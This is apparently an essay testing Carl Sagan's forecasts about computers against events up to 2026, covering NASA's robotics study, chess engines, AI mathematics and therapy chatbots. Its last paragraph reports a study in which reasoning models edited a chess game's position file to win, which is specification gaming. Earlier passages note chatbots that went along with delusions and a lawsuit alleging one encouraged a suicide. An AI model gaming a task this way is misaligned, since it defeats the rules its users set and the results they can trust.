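NASA's Office of Aeronautics and Space Technology wanted to know how machine intelligence and robots could make its missions cheaper and more productive. Ewald Heer of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory organized a study group, with Sagan as chairman and Raj Reddy, a computer scientist at Carnegie-Mellon University, as vice chairman. Its members included Marvin Minsky and Patrick Winston of MIT, both leading figures in machine intelligence. The group was asked to find uses for the technology, estimate the benefits and recommend research. It spent about 2,500 working hours on the study between June 1977 and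 September 1979.

The group first concluded in NASA's *Machine Intelligence and Robotics* (1979) that the agency was 5 to 15 years behind the leading edge of computer science. NASA centers still fed programs into computers in batches of punched cards, and no national network connected their machines. None of the 40 members of a NASA advisory committee on space systems and technology was a computer scientist. The group considered the Viking mission a brilliant success but called its use of robotics "rudimentary". Sagan had described the Viking lander in his essay as a great human achievement. These judgments are compatible because Sagan was comparing Viking with insects, while the group was comparing it with what engineers could by then build.

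The group blamed NASA's mission planning. A failed mission was so costly that directors chose computers that had already flown, and they often chose them five to seven years before launch. By the time a spacecraft reached its target, the hardware was badly out of date. Voyager's planners had to give up many scientific targets at Jupiter and its moons because the onboard computer had too little memory.

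For NASA to catch up, the group recommended a vigorous research program in computer science, machine intelligence and robotics, with its own office at NASA headquarters and at least $10 million a year initially. It thought the budget might eventually approach $100 million, a figure based on the roughly 5 percent of gross earnings that leading computer companies spent on research. The group applied the same percentage to NASA's spending on computer-related work. Half that amount would have matched what the Defense Department's research agency and the National Science Foundation together spent on the field. The group also wanted NASA to put computer scientists on its advisory committees, test newer chips in space and design missions flexibly enough to use technology that arrived after planning began.

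Many of the members worked in the fields that would receive this money, so their advice to spend more on them deserves some suspicion. The evidence that NASA was behind is harder to dismiss, because the punched cards and abandoned targets at Jupiter were facts regardless of how anyone felt about intelligent machines.

The group's forecasts were much more specific than those in the book. It observed that computers were improving about twofold every year in memory, size, cost and efficiency, or a thousandfold in a decade. It expected that ten years later the processor and memory of a large IBM computer would probably fit in a cube five centimeters on a side. It projected that by 2000 automation could cut the cost of a typical mission operation by a factor of 100 to 1,000. It cited an estimate that machine intelligence could save NASA more than a billion dollars a year by then, but warned that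 the true figure could be several times higher or lower.

The NASA study was also clearer about how people and machines would divide the work, which Sagan leaves vague in the book. Spacecraft would make a growing share of elementary decisions, such as how to avoid obstacles, while people kept the high-level ones. Some of the study's examples closely follow the 1975 essay, including a remote machine that stretches out its hand when its operator does. New examples included the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where the operating company began hiring people in 1979, after the accident, to make short trips into highly radioactive areas, often for jobs not much harder than turning a bolt. The group saw strong humanitarian reasons to send robots instead.

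NASA's *Machine Intelligence and Robotics* (1980), the final report, opens with an introduction to the field that is more sober than Sagan's popular writing. It describes a general theory of intelligence as a goal not yet reached, and explains why ordinary language is so hard for computers. People leave out most of what they mean because they expect listeners to fill it in from shared knowledge, so a computer would need much of that knowledge too.

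The group adopted the conclusions of the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon on the social effects. He found little evidence that automation had made workers less satisfied, and argued that any level of technology is compatible with full employment. He expected the changes in factories and offices to be gradual and fairly modest. Simon's view is far calmer than the end of Sagan's essay, partly because Simon was writing about jobs and Sagan about police, courts and war. The group still wrote that if NASA became the lead agency for this research, its duties would include studying the long-term effects of major advances in machine intelligence on individuals and society.

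## The claims tested against the record, 1980 to 2026

Sagan gave a firm date for only one forecast in the closing chapters, that the world's computers would grow from about 200,000 to tens of millions within a decade. It came true on time. By 1987 Commodore had sold several million Commodore 64s alone, and other companies were selling millions of IBM-compatible machines a year. Most of his other claims describe what computers could or couldn't do in 1977, so the test for those is how long each stayed accurate.

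### Chess

David Levy, who had won his bet against the chess programs in 1978, lost all four games of a match against the program Deep Thought in 1989. Deep Thought's engineers then built Deep Blue at IBM. It lost a match to the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1996, and beat him in May 1997 by 3½ points to 2½. Like the Northwestern programs of the 1970s, Deep Blue searched through moves and replies, but it could examine up to 200 million positions a second. Chess masters had also helped tune how it evaluated positions. Still, Deep Blue differed from its predecessors mainly in speed, which fits Moravec's view of the brain's lead over computers better than Sagan's.

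AlphaZero, a later program from DeepMind, complicates this. It started with only the rules of chess and learned by playing against itself. *A General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver and colleagues, 2018) reports a 1,000-game match between AlphaZero and Stockfish, then the leading conventional engine. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest, although it examined about 60,000 positions a second and Stockfish about 60 million. This was not simply a win for clever programming over raw speed, because AlphaZero did far more computing on each position and had gained its skill through training that used thousands of specialized chips.

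A computer may not need search to play chess well. In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, Ruoss and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network to choose a move from the current position without looking ahead. It reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess. The network plays almost entirely by recognizing patterns, whereas Sagan had tied the computer to the analytical left hemisphere.

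For a while, people could still improve an engine's play. In 1998, Kasparov promoted "advanced chess", in which each player consults a computer. In 2005, two American amateurs using ordinary computers won an online tournament that allowed any mix of people and machines. Some of their opponents were grandmasters with their own engines. The amateurs were good at deciding which engine to trust and which lines to examine further.

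Engines have since become so much stronger than any person that a human partner who overrules one at normal speed will nearly always make its play worse. Correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may use engines, is where a person is most likely to still help. Players choose the openings and direct the analysis, but nearly all games at the highest level now end in draws. These draws are weaker evidence than a controlled match between engines with and without human partners, because chess may be a draw when both sides play well enough. But if human partners still added much, some of them should be winning more often.

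### Storage and speed

Sagan thought that a computer able to handle the information in a human brain would take up about ten thousand times the brain's volume. For storage alone, computer hardware is now far denser than the brain by his estimate. His 1977 figure of ten trillion bits, in a brain of about 1,350 cubic centimeters, gives about 7.4 billion bits per cubic centimeter. A two-terabyte microSD card holds 16 trillion bits in 0.165 cubic centimeters (15 by 11 by 1 millimeters). That is about 97 trillion bits per cubic centimeter, or 13,000 times his figure for the brain.

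The result depends on the number of synapses and how much each one stores. By 1979 Sagan had raised the brain's total to 100 trillion bits. Bartol and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic Upper Bound on the Variability of Synaptic Plasticity*, found that synapses in a rat's hippocampus came in about 26 distinguishable sizes. Since 26 is about 2 to the power 4.7, each synapse could store about 4.7 bits, compared with the one bit Sagan had assumed. The last column below applies that value to 100 trillion synapses, which assumes that the whole human brain resembles that small piece of a rat's.

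| | Sagan, 1977 | Sagan, 1979 | At 4.7 bits per synapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bits in the brain | 10 trillion | 100 trillion | 470 trillion |
| Bits per cubic centimeter of brain | 7.4 billion | 74 billion | 350 billion |
| Density of the card relative to the brain | 13,000 times | 1,300 times | 280 times |
| Cards needed to hold the total | 1 | 7 | 30 |

Even on the highest estimate, thirty cards would hold as much as the brain, and they would fit in a teaspoon.

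Comparing a memory card with a brain leaves out most of what a brain does. The card can't process anything, and it needs a computer, which takes up more space and uses power. Synapses store information and help process it. Sagan's ten thousandfold figure was for a machine that could process information as well as store it, so the card reverses only part of his comparison.

It also leaves out energy use. In 2011, when Fujitsu's K was the world's most powerful supercomputer, Scientific American's *Computers versus Brains* estimated that it computed four times as fast as a brain and stored ten times as much data, but was less energy-efficient. The K needed around ten million watts, compared with about 20 for a brain.

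Sagan put the brain's peak rate at one to ten million bits a second. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2025) arrive at a far lower number by measuring what people do. A fast typist produces about ten characters a second. Because English is predictable, each character carries only about one bit, so the typist's output is about ten bits a second. They find similar rates for activities as different as video games and memory contests. They estimate that the senses take in about a billion bits a second.

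At ten bits a second, a person who never slept would produce about 32 billion bits in a century, and one memory card could store the output of 500 such people. That doesn't mean a brain contains so little. Sauerbrei and Pruszynski (2025) object in *The Brain Works at More Than 10 Bits per Second* that the ten-bit figure leaves out the fast, unconscious control of movement, which keeps a person upright and lets a hand correct its path in midair. Sagan's figure falls between the rates for behavior and the senses, and it is hard to call right or wrong without knowing which part of the process he meant to measure.

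### The brain's lead outside arithmetic

In chapter 8, Sagan wrote that the small, slow brain still did much better than the computer at everything except arithmetic. Mathematical proof is a good test of this claim because finding a proof takes far more than calculation. The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, was the most famous open problem in mathematics. It concerns the zeta function, whose zeros determine how the prime numbers depart from their average spacing. Riemann thought it very likely that all the zeros in a certain strip of the plane lie on the line down its middle, but he did not pursue a proof.

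In August 2026 an Anthropic employee asked the company's AI model, Claude, to resolve the Riemann hypothesis. Claude could not, but it produced a new result about the zeros and, according to Anthropic, recommended that a human number theorist check the work. On November 20, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the hypothesis that he had found with Claude. *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Dupré, 2026) gives its length as more than 250,000 pages. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean community confirmed that it is correct.

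Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reproduces much of Alpöge's account. The proof descends from Stepanov's argument for an easier version of the problem. That argument depends on multiplicity, roughly the number of times a function reaches zero at the same point, which has no obvious counterpart for whole numbers. Alpöge had seen two ideas work together in a simplified setting and steered the work toward a similar situation in the real problem. Claude then proposed imitating multiplicity with a long chain of constructions known as theta lifts, and suggested how long the chain should be. Alpöge thought that suggestion alone would make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

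Sagan warned against expecting creativity from computers in the near future, and he was right. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus did worse over a much shorter period. As recently as July 2026, they expected a proof in the 2040s, and just before the announcement they still expected it in 2035.

The brain still outperforms computers at some kinds of seeing. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested 25 models on 522 questions about images and videos, such as whether a car would fit between two parked ones or why a person stopped running after a bus. People got 93.1 percent right, while the best model, GPT-6 Astra, got 53.6 percent. The researchers attributed 53 percent of the models' mistakes to perception, 41 percent to failures to infer something the picture only implied, and 5 percent to faulty logic. Letting models manipulate the images with software tools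 narrowed the gap but did not close it.

The human score is probably a little inflated, because the researchers kept a question only if every reviewer agreed on the answer, and they discarded about 85 percent of the questions they wrote. This selection can't explain a gap of 40 points. But the gap is shrinking. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scored 23.5 percent on the same questions, and its later Opus 5.5 scored 44.6 percent.

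AI models are inconsistent on easier questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 prompts that most people would find simple, such as counting the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8 percent when they had to be right every time across repeated attempts and close variants of a question. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers. The researchers chose questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so the scores are a poor guide to how often models fail in ordinary use. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 visual questions that people find easy, also found consistent weaknesses.

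Sagan's general statement is no longer true, but a narrower version about sight still is. In 1978 Moravec identified vision as the area where computers were furthest behind, and he was a better guide than Sagan to what would take longest.

### Working with the machine

Sagan expected a partnership between intelligent people and intelligent machines. Many people now work with AI, so he was right in a loose sense, but it is less clear whether the two do better together than either would alone. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people working alone, but worse than the better of the two working alone. Combining them tended to help when the person was the stronger partner and to hurt when the AI was. Combinations also did better at creating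 things, such as text, than at making decisions.

Later experiments on working with AI have had mixed results. Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2025), in *The Cybernetic Teammate*, gave product-development problems to 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble, and individuals with AI did about as well as pairs without it. Becker and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, randomly allowed or barred AI on each of 246 tasks that 16 programmers did on software they knew well. The programmers took 19 percent longer with AI, but afterward believed it had made them 20 percent faster.

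AI has improved a great deal since then. METR, the organization behind that trial, ran it again with newer tools and reported in February 2026 that AI was probably speeding programmers up. It couldn't say by how much, partly because many programmers no longer wanted to do tasks without AI. Their reluctance is a small step, on the human side, toward the union Kemeny imagined, in which neither partner could survive alone.

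A partnership between a person and a computer can perform much worse than the computer alone. In *Reliability of LLMs as Medical Assistants for the General Public*, Bean and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain written descriptions of an illness. When the chatbots received the descriptions directly, they identified a relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases. People using the same chatbots did so in less than 34.5 percent of cases, no better than people who used whatever they would normally turn to at home. Users often left out important details or did not pick the right answer from the ones the chatbot offered. Sagan had expected such omissions on questions as complex as the Vietnam War, but they also occur when people ask about headaches. The chatbots in this study dated from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details.

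Scientists, the group Sagan knew best, mostly report that AI helps. Codreanu and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 of them in the United States and Britain, who estimated that it saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week. Their estimate should be treated with caution because Google, which sells AI, took part in the study, and because the programmers were wrong about their own speed. About 41 percent of the scientists also said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25 percent said it had shrunk. If AI produces ideas faster than people can test them, testing will limit the pace of research.

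In Sagan's example from Arecibo, the computer did the sifting and people made the decisions. In the work on the Riemann hypothesis, people still picked the problem and took responsibility for the result, but the machine did much of the inventing. The August paper names Claude as its author and credits the argument and its verification to the model. Jarred Sumner, an engineer, posed the problem and guided the investigation, and two mathematicians took responsibility for communicating the result. In November Alpöge chose the direction, but he wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

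It is too early to say whether the partnership between people and computers in mathematics will last longer than the one in chess did. Unlike chess, mathematics requires someone to decide which questions are worth asking, and there are no fixed rules for deciding. Jastrow expected the partnership to be a short stage before machines went on alone, and his view seems less eccentric now than it did in 1978.

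### Therapy by computer

When Sagan proposed therapist programs in 1975, he made testing a condition, and researchers have since done some of that testing. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz and colleagues, 2025) reports on 210 adults with symptoms of depression or anxiety, or at high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers gave 106 of them four weeks with Therabot, a chatbot developed at Dartmouth College, and put the other 104 on a waiting list. Among those with depression, scores on a standard symptom scale fell by 6.1 points with the chatbot and 2.6 points without it. Anxiety and eating problems also improved more in the Therabot group. Participants used the chatbot for more than six hours on average, and rated their bond with it about as highly as patients usually rate their bond with a human therapist.

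The trial is good evidence that a carefully built program can help some people for a couple of months. It does not show that the program is as good as a therapist, because the comparison group received no treatment. Staff also watched the conversations and could step in. Nobody measured whether the patients came to think of themselves as objects, which was Weizenbaum's deeper worry.

Most people who tell their troubles to a chatbot use a general-purpose one with no such supervision. *Expressing Stigma and Inappropriate Responses Prevents LLMs from Safely Replacing Mental Health Providers* (Moore et al., 2025) found that models showed stigma toward some conditions and sometimes went along with delusions. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. The same month Illinois banned the use of AI to provide therapy,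 with fines of up to $10,000 per violation, though licensed therapists may still use it for administrative work.

Sagan listed confidentiality as one of several important steps still to be worked out, and it is still a problem. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, pointed out in July 2025 that conversations with ChatGPT lack the legal protection that covers conversations with a therapist. But the lawsuit and the Illinois ban concern safety, which Sagan hardly considers in his essay beyond asking for tests.

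### What the closing chapters leave out

Neither chapter 8 nor chapter 9 discusses machines that act against their users' wishes or machines that design better machines. Sagan comes close to both subjects when he mentions checkers programs that learned from experience and notes that the Viking lander's computer sometimes reacted in ways its engineers had not foreseen. But he treats the surprises as a sign of intelligence and does not ask whether they could be dangerous. He warns that computers were not yet wise enough to make important decisions, not that a capable machine might pursue the wrong goal.

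These ideas were not obscure in 1977. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that a machine might carry out the purpose people gave it even if they had meant something slightly different. I. J. Good, a British statistician, argued in 1965 that a machine cleverer than any person could design still better ones, leading to an "intelligence explosion". *The Mind of the Machine*, an essay from the late 1960s, quotes Marvin Minsky's remark that once machines crossed the threshold of intelligence, "the world will not be the same". Minsky later served in Sagan's NASA study group. Sagan's book was about the evolution of the brain, so he had no duty to cover these ideas, but they bear directly on whether a partnership would be stable.

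Sagan returned to the subject 17 years later in *Pale Blue Dot* (1994). He lists what computers could already do, including beating grandmasters at chess and writing presentable short stories, and then asks what will happen when smart machines can manufacture smarter ones. Parts of the list overstated what computers could do in 1994. He wrote that they outperformed world champions at checkers, but Marion Tinsley had beaten the best program, Chinook, in 1992, and withdrew from their 1994 rematch because of illness after six draws.

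Sagan doesn't answer his question. He moves on to cosmology in the next paragraph, because the chapter is about how science has undermined beliefs in human specialness, starting with the belief that the Earth is at the center of the universe. In that context, smarter machines would be one more lesson in humility, and he doesn't hint that they might also be dangerous.

Others now treat the question as urgent. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that whatever method solved the Riemann hypothesis should work for anything with a definite test, and that this unfortunately includes making AI better at making AI. The argument is plausible, but the proof alone doesn't establish it. A computer can check a proof with certainty and with little computation. Testing whether a new AI design is better usually requires training it and running experiments, which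 takes time and expensive hardware.

Some evidence of machines acting against people's wishes already comes from chess. In *Demonstrating Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Bondarenko and colleagues (2025) told AI models to win against the chess engine Stockfish and gave them access to the computer running the game. Some models, including OpenAI's o1-preview, edited the file that recorded the position to give themselves a winning one. They were following the instruction to win, though nobody had told them to cheat.
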